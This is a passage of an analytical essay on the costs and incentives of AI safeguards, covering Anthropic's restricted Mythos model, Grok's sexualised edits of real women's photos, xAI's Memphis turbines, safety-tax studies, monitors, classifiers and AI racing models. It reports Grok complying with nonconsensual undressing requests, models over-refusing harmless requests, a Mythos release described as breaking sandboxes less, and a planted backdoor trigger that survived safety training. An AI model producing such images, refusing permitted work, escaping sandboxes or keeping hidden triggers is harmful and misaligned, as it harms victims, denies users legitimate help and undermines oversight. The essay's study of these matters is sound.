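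Anthropic's reason for the shorter deadline is that different AI models increasingly find the same bug, so keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time. This is plausible, but the shorter deadline helps users only if maintainers can meet it. Anthropic already holds reports of serious flaws that remain undisclosed past the 90-day limit. If maintainers cannot repair a flaw in 30 days, publishing it alerts attackers before users have a patch. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

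### Who received access

A small hospital or software firm outside the programme faced the same attackers without the same tool. The company HaystackID made this objection in a newsletter when Anthropic expanded the programme in June. The launch partners were mostly large American companies that already employed many security engineers.

Giving partners priority can still protect other people, since a repair to Windows or Linux reaches everyone who installs it. Anthropic chose the June group partly on this basis and estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. That group added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The argument doesn't apply to software that a small firm writes for itself, because no partner will repair it.

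The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details that others needed to check its claims. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but the secrecy also let it advertise results that nobody could examine. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

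Some outside evidence suggests that the model was ahead in spring. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. By November the lead in finding bugs looked smaller. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs discovered by the newest Mythos had been missed by every other leading model the firm tested, which means at least one other model had found each of the rest. In any case, a company can be motivated by both publicity and protection, and it may find it easier to make a sacrifice for safety that also improves its reputation.

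Anthropic has gradually relaxed the restriction, and seven months after the original decision it was selling its best model with only particular uses restricted. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams and open-source maintainers can apply. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet the most trusted group. In November Anthropic released one model in two versions, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. Fable 5.2 is broadly available but blocks high-risk requests, such as requests for code to attack a system, and a less capable model answers them instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and goes mainly to vetted users.

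### Grok and the photographs

In late December 2025, X, Musk's social network, made it easy for users to have Grok, xAI's chatbot, edit any picture posted there. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, often in a public reply that the woman and her acquaintances could see. Anyone whose photograph was on X could be targeted, and even those who used X or Grok had no control over a stranger's request.

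xAI could have blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing before it launched the feature. This would have stopped some legitimate work, such as a swimwear shop editing pictures of its own models, and perhaps put off subscribers who wanted fewer limits. Most other uses of the image tool would have continued. xAI published no estimate of the cost, but it announced a block of this kind within about three weeks, which suggests that the engineering was not a serious obstacle.

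The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group used software to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X in that period, then scaled up the result.

The sample was large enough for the main estimate. If a share $p$ of a random sample of $n$ images is sexualised, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

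$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.65$ and $n = 20{,}000$, the 95% margin of sampling error is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in 4.6 million. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error could move it by about a fifth in either direction.

The Center's definition matters more than its sampling. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear without examining the requests behind them, so the total includes invented people and perhaps some who had agreed to the edit. We therefore can't use it to work out how many people Grok harmed. The New York Times, using a narrower approach, estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Even if only a small fraction of those showed real women who had not consented, there were many thousands of victims.

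Authorities acted before xAI restricted the feature. India's technology ministry demanded changes on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok on 8 January. The next day, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images there, and those who did were easier to trace, but X was charging for access to a tool that still produced them. People who did not pay could still make them in the separate Grok app.

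Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation. On 14 January California's attorney general opened another. That day X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on the network to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would stop users from creating such images in places where they were illegal.

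The new limits did not work everywhere. Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, warning that the people shown had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43, about two-thirds, at the end of the month. These were small tests by people looking for failures, but they used the kind of request that the policy should have stopped.

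The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider criminal inquiry. The British and European investigations were still open later that month. By then, regulators had secured limits on the feature, but they could not recall images that users had already copied.

### Gas turbines near Memphis

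xAI opened its first large data centre, Colossus, in a disused factory in south-west Memphis in 2024. The company says it took 122 days to build. The electricity grid could not supply enough power that quickly, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts for the site only in November 2024. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers, which it could connect to a gas pipeline and run without waiting for new grid equipment.

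The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The people exposed live in nearby neighbourhoods such as Boxtown, a historically Black community already surrounded by heavy industry. xAI could have waited for grid power, run fewer chips, or fitted pollution controls before it started the turbines. One such control, selective catalytic reduction, mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The equipment costs money and can delay a project. xAI has not published the cost of these options.

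The dispute over permits began because xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment. Shelby County's health department accepted that mobile turbines did not need an air permit if they stayed in one place for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, argued that the federal Clean Air Act contains no such exemption for machines of this size. In spring 2025 its aerial photographs showed 35 turbines on the site, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. The center estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

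On 2 July 2025 the county granted a permit, valid until 2 January 2027, for 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 megawatts. xAI said its temporary turbines complied with the law and that, with the new controls, the site would have the lowest emissions of any facility of its kind in the country. The permit came about a year late for residents, because the turbines were already running while the county decided what to allow.

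Measurements have not established how much the air worsened. The City of Memphis tested at three places over two days in June 2025 and found no pollutant at a dangerous level. The Law Center replied that the tests were too short and left out ozone, the main component of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data centre had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. But peak levels can rise much more than average levels, and satellites measure gas through a column of air rather than at the height where people breathe. Neither result shows how much illness the turbines caused. For that, researchers would need data from ground monitors that had run for months before and after the turbines started.

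xAI used the same method again for its second Memphis data centre. It placed turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also allowed temporary units to run without a permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and a subsidiary in federal court the following month, alleging that they had been running 27 turbines in Southaven illegally. xAI relies on the exemption for temporary equipment, so the case may decide whether a developer can start generating power first and apply for permission later.

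### Who acted first, and for whom

Anthropic restricted its model before any outside authority required it to. X restricted Grok's image tools only after governments intervened. In Memphis, local groups objected to the turbines before the county limited them.

The victims were easiest to identify in the Grok case. A woman could find the altered picture, recognise herself and often see who had asked for it. In Memphis, residents could show they lived near the turbines, but a person with asthma could not prove that xAI's exhaust caused a particular attack. The people Anthropic protected were the hardest to identify, since nobody knows whose password a criminal would have stolen.

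Commercial incentives explain the differences between these cases better than whether developers could identify the people at risk. Grok's victims were identifiable, yet they did not receive the quickest protection. Anthropic could hold back one product for two months while selling its others and winning large customers through the programme. For xAI, waiting for grid power would have postponed the whole data centre. Restricting Grok was probably the smallest commercial sacrifice of the three, but X still waited until governments had stepped in, so a small sacrifice did not guarantee prompt action either.

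## How much capability, compute and usefulness do safeguards cost?

Neither Anthropic nor xAI has quantified the tradeoffs of its choices, but researchers can measure the effects of some safeguards more easily by testing the same model with and without them.

### The safety tax as a formula

Safety training usually comes late in a model's development and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The simplest measure of what this costs is

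$$T = S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}$$

where $S$ is the model's score on a fixed set of harmless tasks, such as maths problems and coding exercises. A model that solves 80% of the tasks before safety training and 76% after it has paid a safety tax of 4 points. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use this definition. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, a separate team, count any negative result as zero, which hides cases where safety training makes a model better.

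*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human ratings lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. Given the larger models' gains, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in defining the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes.

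The formula leaves out how much safety the training achieved, so a weak safeguard can look like a good trade-off. It also leaves out computing power and staff time. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) points out that harmless tasks such as algebra rarely trigger a model's safety training. A model could therefore keep its maths score while refusing half of a nurse's questions about overdoses.

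### Cheaper ways to train for safety

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Learning to reason made the models less safe. Subsequent safety training restored much of the safety but lowered accuracy on three standard tests of reasoning.

How much accuracy the models lost depended on the training examples. SafeChain, a dataset whose examples include written reasoning, reduced accuracy less than DirectRefusal, which teaches a model to refuse outright, but DirectRefusal made the models safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain would do less damage to models similar to the DeepSeek model that produced its examples. But in the DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less than it did in other models.

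Other researchers have since looked for safety training methods that reduce capability less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that shortens the reasoning in the safety examples and another that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues instead change the direction of each training step. A computer trains a model by calculating a *gradient*, which tells it how to adjust every parameter to do better on the current examples. An adjustment that makes the model refuse more harmful requests may also make it worse at following ordinary instructions. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, first calculates gradients for small samples of ordinary tasks. It then removes from the safety gradient $g$ whatever lies along those directions. For one ordinary skill, with its direction $u$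 scaled to length 1, the corrected gradient is

$$\tilde g = g - (g \cdot u)\,u$$

In a model with two parameters, the safety gradient might be $(3, 4)$ and an ordinary skill might depend only on the first parameter, so that $u = (1, 0)$. The corrected gradient is then $(0, 4)$. Training still makes the second adjustment but drops the first, which would have disturbed the skill. The method protects only the skills in the samples, and only approximately, because it assumes small steps. The directions shift as the model changes, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

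The team tried this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. These are some of its scores, where higher is better:

| Test | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After safety training with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 44.83 | 95.53 | 97.14 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.33 | 51.94 | 63.96 |
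| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.50 | 72.14 | 70.64 |
| Understanding deliberately altered text (AdvGLUE) | 77.55 | 66.92 | 72.35 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.33 | 0.53 | 3.03 |

Projection reduced the average loss across the six tests of general ability from 5.1 points to 1.9. It almost eliminated the loss in following instructions but doubled the loss in general knowledge.

The team's headline result is harder to interpret. It is the average percentage change across all ten tests, including the safety tests, and projection raises it from 33.98% to 42.74%. About 86% of that rise comes from SimpleQA. The model initially answered so few SimpleQA questions correctly that a change of 2.5 points is a very large percentage change. The team advises readers to look at the individual tests.

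In one comparison, projection also lengthened safety training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. The common alternative, mixing ordinary examples into the safety data, took just over four hours.

SAVeR² uses a similar correction, but only when the safety gradient would make reasoning worse. It trains models by reinforcement learning, using another AI model to grade whether the reasoning and the answer are safe, consistent and useful. Its developers say it effectively eliminates the safety tax. In a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, it raised the average safety score from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average score on maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the average score on maths, coding and knowledge rose slightly.

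Those averages include some real losses on individual tests. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one of the two coding tests. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 points in general knowledge, partly offset by a gain of 3.3 points on the AIME math competition, which is one problem out of 30. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the claim. It rules out the largest source of loss from each small step but only limits the rest, which need not be zero.

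Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, while models with 6.9 billion parameters were still learning language from general text. They added artificial documents, making up about 1% of the text, in which AI systems face a tempting but harmful option and reject it. On questions that offered one acceptable and one harmful action, how often the models chose the harmful one fell from 45% to 9%.

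After all the models had received the same later training, the ordinary model averaged 0.49 on seven benchmarks, and the model trained on the documents throughout averaged 0.45. Adding the documents only near the end gave 0.47, and a developer can do that to a model it already has. Tice and colleagues consider the loss minimal, but each training run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so they could train each version only once and can't tell how much of the loss is chance. A developer that competes on benchmark scores might also hesitate to give up 2 to 4 points.

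### Monitors, classifiers and data filters

Safeguards outside the model need not lower its scores, but they use computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, so the effect on a whole training run depends on how much of the run is inference that needs monitoring. RL involves a lot of inference because the model has to attempt each task before the attempt can be scored.

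Suppose that 60% of a run's computing is monitored inference. A 20% overhead on that part adds

$$0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.12$$

or 12%, to the whole. A run that would have taken 50 days now takes 56 on the same hardware. If only 30% of the computing were monitored inference, the run would take 53 days. A developer with spare chips could instead use 12% more of them and finish on time, so the same safeguard can cost either money or delay.

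OpenAI has not published the monitored share for any of its runs. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson described the 20% as an internal research cost, so the figure doesn't show what monitoring customers in the same way would cost.

The 20% also excludes time lost to responding to alarms. When a monitor flags something, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A monitor that raises many false alarms could therefore delay a run by more than its computing overhead suggests. The 20% also leaves out the weeks of RL training that OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face breach.

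Anthropic checks customers' conversations with *classifiers*, separate models that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. This figure assumes an efficient implementation, and Anthropic had already reduced the added computing by basing the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

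The overhead has since fallen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four systems, including Anthropic's reconstruction of the earlier design, and the newest uses the least computing power and is the hardest to defeat. That system first uses a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations, so it doesn't need to run a second large model. It uses heavier classifiers only in a second stage.

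A two-stage system saves money because most conversations are harmless and need only the cheaper first check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first check adds 1% to the cost of a conversation and the second adds 25%. If the first check sends 4% of conversations to the second, the average overhead is $1\% + 0.04 \times 25\% = 2\%$. Running the second check on every conversation would add 25%, more than ten times as much.

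Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model never learns it. Tice and colleagues offer a partial indication of how filtering affects capability. They removed documents about AI, 9.3% of the main training text, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. The average benchmark score fell from 0.49 to 0.48.

But benchmarks on school science, maths and common sense hardly depend on text about AI. A filter for dangerous biology would remove documents similar to those a model must be trained on to help a medical student or vaccine researcher. Average benchmark scores could again barely change while performance in virology fell sharply. Unlike a classifier, a data filter also can't make exceptions for trusted users, because the model lacks the knowledge.

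### The burden on legitimate users

XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, includes the question "how do I kill a Python process?" The user wants to stop a Python program, but a model that has learned to avoid violent words may refuse.

SAVeR² shows how badly the safety tax formula can miss this problem. In its over-refusal test, the model wrongly refused 4.67% of harmless requests before safety training and 47.67% after training without special precautions. Sun, Liu and colleagues then added harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones to the training data and rewarded useful answers to them. Wrong refusals fell to 22.33%, still almost five times the original rate, and safety fell by about 3 points.

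These tests use deliberately confusing requests, so an ordinary user would meet far fewer refusals. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Some of those refusals may have been right.

Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few users may be refused often. If 1% of conversations involved security or biology work and all the additional refusals fell on them, the classifiers would block 38% of those conversations. The true distribution is unlikely to be that uneven, but refusals probably do cluster in those fields. A security engineer checking that a flaw is real may need the same code as an attacker, and a biologist studying how a virus spreads may ask questions that would also interest someone hoping to spread it. The classifier works from the text of the request, which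 often isn't enough to establish reliably who sent it or why.

Vetted access to Mythos 5.2 reduces this problem for defenders who qualify. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request from other defenders, a weaker model answers instead. That is better than no answer, but because it replaces a visible refusal, a count of refusals could leave out these cases.

Anthropic also loosened some of its safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained. The complaints are good evidence that the safeguards hindered paying users. Whether the looser settings are safe enough is harder to judge from complaints, because people whom a filter has protected from an attack don't know it and have no reason to contact the company. A developer that adjusts its filters mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them.

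Safeguards burden speakers of some languages more than others. Yoon and colleagues translated 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding questions into five languages. They gave each question to four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, and to versions of those models that no longer refused. Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful.

In a check on three of the models, the judge preferred the answer without safeguards in 31.6% of comparisons in English, 35.8% in Chinese, 41.2% in Thai and 44.3% in Korean. A second judge gave similar gaps, and native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese usually agreed with the first judge about which answer was better.

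A share of 50% would mean the two versions were equally helpful, so the safeguarded models gave better answers on average in all four languages, though their advantage was smaller in the languages other than English. Removing refusals may have damaged the models in other ways, in which case these results would understate how much safety training reduces helpfulness. The comparison between languages is more reliable, because Yoon and colleagues found that any such damage was about the same in each.

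Outright refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest questions. On the others, the safeguarded models refused about as rarely as the unrestricted ones, and they lost mostly because their answers had fewer usable steps or were less comprehensive. A user who receives such an answer may never learn that a better one was possible.

Unlike the other three models, Qwen3 lost more usefulness to safeguards in English than in other languages. Yoon and colleagues conclude that its safeguards often failed to activate in other languages. The safeguards would then obstruct a Thai speaker less, but a malicious user could exploit the same gap to do more harm to third parties.

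### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these measurements come from models far smaller and older than the ones now causing the most concern. Whether they apply to larger models depends partly on how the cost grows with size. Canale made the first preregistered attempt to measure this, which means publishing the plan of analysis before looking at the results. Canale defines the *alignment burden* $B$ as the resources needed to bring a model to a fixed safety target and assumes that

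$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $a$ is a constant and the exponent $\alpha$ gives the rate of growth. If $\alpha$ is below 1, a model ten times larger needs less than ten times the safety effort, so safety takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows in step with the model.

In the first study, Canale used public data on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained to resist inputs designed to fool them. The computing power needed to keep successful attacks below 10% grew as model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78, below the value of 1 at which computing power would grow in proportion to model size.

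A second study covered Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (exponent −0.05), while the effort needed to correct risky preferences that the models stated grew with an exponent of 0.48. The exponent for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, was 0.89, but this estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true value was below 1. Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger would set off. Safety training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived at four of the five model sizes when the trainer didn't know the trigger.

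These results are encouraging for problems that researchers know how to find and correct, but they may understate the burden on larger models. If the burden has several parts, a part that is negligible in a small model but grows quickly will eventually dominate, and Canale proves that a curve fitted to small models then underestimates later growth. The Qwen2.5 results hint at this, because the exponents for false answers and risky preferences rose towards 1 among the largest models. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Canale makes no claim about frontier systems.

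The largest direct test of a safety training method designed to limit capability loss is SAVeR² on DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 with 671 billion parameters. The share of responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%, while the score on the only general test in the main comparison, which measures knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. The method still worked, and the measured capability loss remained small, at nearly fifty times the size of the 14-billion-parameter model. This is some reason to expect that safety training can work on frontier models with little capability loss, at least for answering questions.

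The result is weaker evidence about agents, because none of these tests measures whether safety training makes a model worse at tasks lasting many hours or makes it abandon legitimate work when one step resembles an attack. Outsiders cannot easily measure these effects because developers do not release the versions of their models without safety training.

Engineering has clearly reduced both the loss of benchmark scores from safety training and the computing power that classifiers need. For monitoring agents, OpenAI has published only one estimate, which isn't enough to show a trend. Developers may be able to reduce the computing power for monitoring as they did for classifiers, by running the more demanding check only on suspicious cases, but people would still have to investigate the alarms.

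Over-refusal has fallen in tests but will probably remain the hardest drawback of safeguards to remove. Better training can stop a model from refusing harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, but it can't establish whether a person asking for attack code owns the target server. To check this, a developer has to verify users, which costs money and shuts out legitimate users who can't prove who they are.

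## Why would a developer choose less caution than outsiders want?

A safeguard can be worth several times its cost and still lose money for the developer that pays for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could spend another $200 million testing a finished model, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 4% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $2 billion and outsiders $20 billion.

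The tests lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, so the developer expects to save 3% of $2 billion, or $60 million. It declines to spend $200 million on the tests. With outsiders' losses included, the expected saving is 3% of $22 billion, or $660 million. On average, the tests would leave society $460 million better off and the developer $140 million worse off.

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the tests would save it the full $660 million, and it would choose to run them. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If this one can lose at most $5 billion, the tests save it only $150 million, and it declines again. An accident would then leave the victims with $17 billion of losses that the developer could not cover. The developer would need about $6.7 billion of its own at stake before the tests paid for themselves ($200 million divided by 0.03).

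An optimistic developer might decline to run the tests even if it could pay for the whole loss. Suppose it believes accidents are a quarter as likely as they really are. It then expects the tests to cut the risk from 1% to 0.25%. On a $22 billion loss, that reduction is worth $165 million, still less than the tests cost.

### A developer and a regulator who disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues study both problems, harm to other people and optimism about that harm, in a model they revised in May 2026. A developer has already designed an AI system, which it can sell in the short run and again in the long run. It has no competitors, so it charges the most that households will pay. Each additional user does a little harm to every household, including those that bought nothing. The developer is more optimistic than society about this harm, and neither can persuade the other.

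Let $p$ be the price, $N$ the number of households and $h$ the expected harm to each household from one more user. The number $\chi$ measures how much the developer itself suffers, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as one household). In the long run, the developer sells to everyone if

$$p \ge \chi h_d$$

where $h_d$ is its own estimate of $h$. A regulator that counts everybody's losses would allow the sale only if

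$$p \ge (N + \chi)\,h_s$$

where $h_s$ is society's estimate.

Suppose the price is 7 and one more user costs each of a million households 0.00001. Together the households lose 10, so each sale does more harm than good. The developer sells anyway because it counts at most 0.00001 of that loss. The developer and society agree about the harm here. If the developer were also optimistic, it would sell in even more cases where society would not.

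A trial on a limited number of users can reveal more about the harm before the long-run decision. A larger trial is more likely to give an answer, but it exposes more people. When a trial is worthwhile, its best size is

$$\mu = \left(\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \kappa$$

up to a maximum of $\kappa$, the number of users that guarantees an answer. $\Lambda$ is the expected future gain from the information divided by the net cost of adding one more person to the trial. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that small trials are more informative.

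The developer's $\Lambda$ is higher than society's because the developer ignores most of the harm and expects better results from the trial. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the developer's $\Lambda$ is twice society's, the developer wants a trial four times as large as the one society would want.

This is why approval of the final release is not enough. A regulator with no power in the short run can block a harmful system later, but by then the developer may have tested it on too many people, or skipped the trial and sold it to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues make a similar point about bans on high-risk systems in the March 2025 version of their paper. Under such a ban, developers would still test and deploy moderately risky systems too widely.

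In the 2026 version, the regulator reaches the social optimum by capping the size of the trial and then deciding whether to allow release. It does not need to know what the developer believes, because whenever the cap applies, every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the cap.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the system is already built. In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues also let the developer choose how novel a system to build, and they found that testing plus approval did not guarantee an efficient outcome. The 2026 version avoids this problem by starting with a finished system. It also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the developer's optimism is justified, the same policy keeps a useful system from people who would benefit from it.

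### When a company cannot pay for the harm

A regulator could instead charge the developer for harm after it happens. In the model, this works perfectly if both hold the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects a smaller bill than the regulator does, so it takes too much risk.

Limited liability, which protects a company's owners from losing more than they invested, weakens the charge even when nobody is optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues model it by capping the charge in each period at the developer's sales revenue for that period. Suppose the price is again 7, and there is a 10% chance that the system is harmful, in which case each sale does 100 worth of harm to others. The expected harm is 10 per sale, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would not sell. With the cap, the developer pays 7 per sale if the system proves harmful and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.7,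 so it sells. It would still sell if the possible harm were 1,000 per sale.

Charging for expected harm in advance works better. The regulator sets a charge of 10 per sale, the cap reduces it to 7, and the developer can no longer profit from selling. But trials would still be too large. Once the charge has taken all the revenue from a trial, adding another person costs the developer little or nothing, and the developer still benefits later from what it learns. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

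Guerreiro and colleagues include mandatory insurance among the measures that work in advance. An insurer that charged careful developers less would give them a reason to test. But major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, so developers may find it hard to buy this insurance.

### Racing models

The developer in that model has no rivals. A developer with rivals may also lose the market to one of them if it takes more care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described an early version of this problem as a game in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the game again. Firms with different capabilities compete to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses a level of safety, with more safety slowing it down. The game also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a firm minds a rival winning.

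A simple two-firm example shows how these fit together. Let a firm's speed be its capability minus its safety level, and let the safety level also be the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. Each firm values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at $1-e$ and a disaster at 0, where $e$ is enmity. If both firms know that the leader's capability is higher by $\Delta$, the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is

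$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth $0.4 \times 0.5$, or 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity doubles to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. A close race between bitter rivals is therefore the most dangerous kind, even before anyone counts the harm to outsiders, who do not appear in these payoffs at all.

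In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that even the risk of a terrible disaster would not make two rival firms slow their development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Suppose that deploying AGI first is worth 10 to a firm, that each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that the first deployment carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whichever firm makes it. A firm that deploys first expects $10 - 20 = -10$. If it waits, its rival deploys and it expects −20. So it deploys, although both firms would be better off if neither did.

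If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 instead, the two figures become −190 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 10. The size of the loss doesn't affect the decision because the firm suffers it either way. Tan calls the conditions in which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

The cancellation requires the risk to be the same whoever goes first. With the original cost of 100, a firm that knew its own rushed system carried a 35% risk and its rival's more careful one carried 20% would expect −25 from deploying and −20 from waiting, so it would wait. Most firms may think they are more careful than their rivals, which would give them the opposite incentive.

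Danger can slow a race in other models too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms keep racing when the shared risk is low, but not when it is high. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which firms can keep cooperating if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference from Tan's own model to timing, because firms in the 2025 model decide before the race begins, while Tan's are already in it.

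Tan proposes making firms share the prize or holding them liable for both competitors' losses. That liability would still not cover anyone else's losses, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Tan responds that small and large disasters come from the same technical failures, so the threat of liability would make both less likely.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Dividing the industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a competitor would hurt them anyway.

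Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. An article from the university's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI in any industry, but it could make AGI more dangerous where there are few firms and would make it safer where there are many. A regulator would have to know which kind of industry it faced. That depends partly on how much firms value winning and fear a catastrophe, which the regulator cannot observe directly.

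*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a firm's or a country's interest. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers suppose and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, correcting racers' mistaken beliefs could be part of the remedy, whereas the racers in Tan's model already fully understand their situation.

### Reputation, customers, staff and fear of regulation

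Other pressures make developers more careful. In the opening example, the developer would choose the tests only if these pressures raised what it would lose in an accident from $2 billion to about $6.7 billion. Whether they add to the developer's loss when outsiders are harmed depends on who learns of the harm and what those people can withhold from the developer.

Customers can pay less or refuse to buy, but they mostly do so to protect themselves. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, customers who overlook the danger lose even that protection, because the developer can charge them as if the system were harmless to them. A large customer may have more influence than a household, especially a government that can make safeguards for outsiders a condition of a contract.

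Customers also incidentally protect outsiders when the same defect can harm both. An agent that ignores its permissions can delete a customer's files or break into an outsider's server, so customers who demand obedient agents make outsiders safer too. The interests of customers and outsiders diverge when a safeguard blocks something a customer wants. Anthropic loosened some of its safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers complained, and xAI's customers benefited from the early opening of a data centre whose exhaust reached other people's homes.

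A developer's concern for its reputation can protect people who aren't its customers, but only if the public can connect the harm to the developer. Making that connection was possible after the break-in at Hugging Face but is much harder with exhaust from a data centre. The same concern also gives the developer a reason to hide an accident that nobody else has noticed. And the public may reward an impressive announcement as much as a real reduction in harm, which was part of Schneier's complaint about Project Glasswing.

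Employees often know about a danger before the public does, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Tan points to prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading AI companies in 2024 because they thought the companies were putting release schedules ahead of safety. Their resignations show that some employees will give up a job over safety, but also that these researchers had not been able to change the schedules from inside. Employees who own shares in the company may also want it to move fast.

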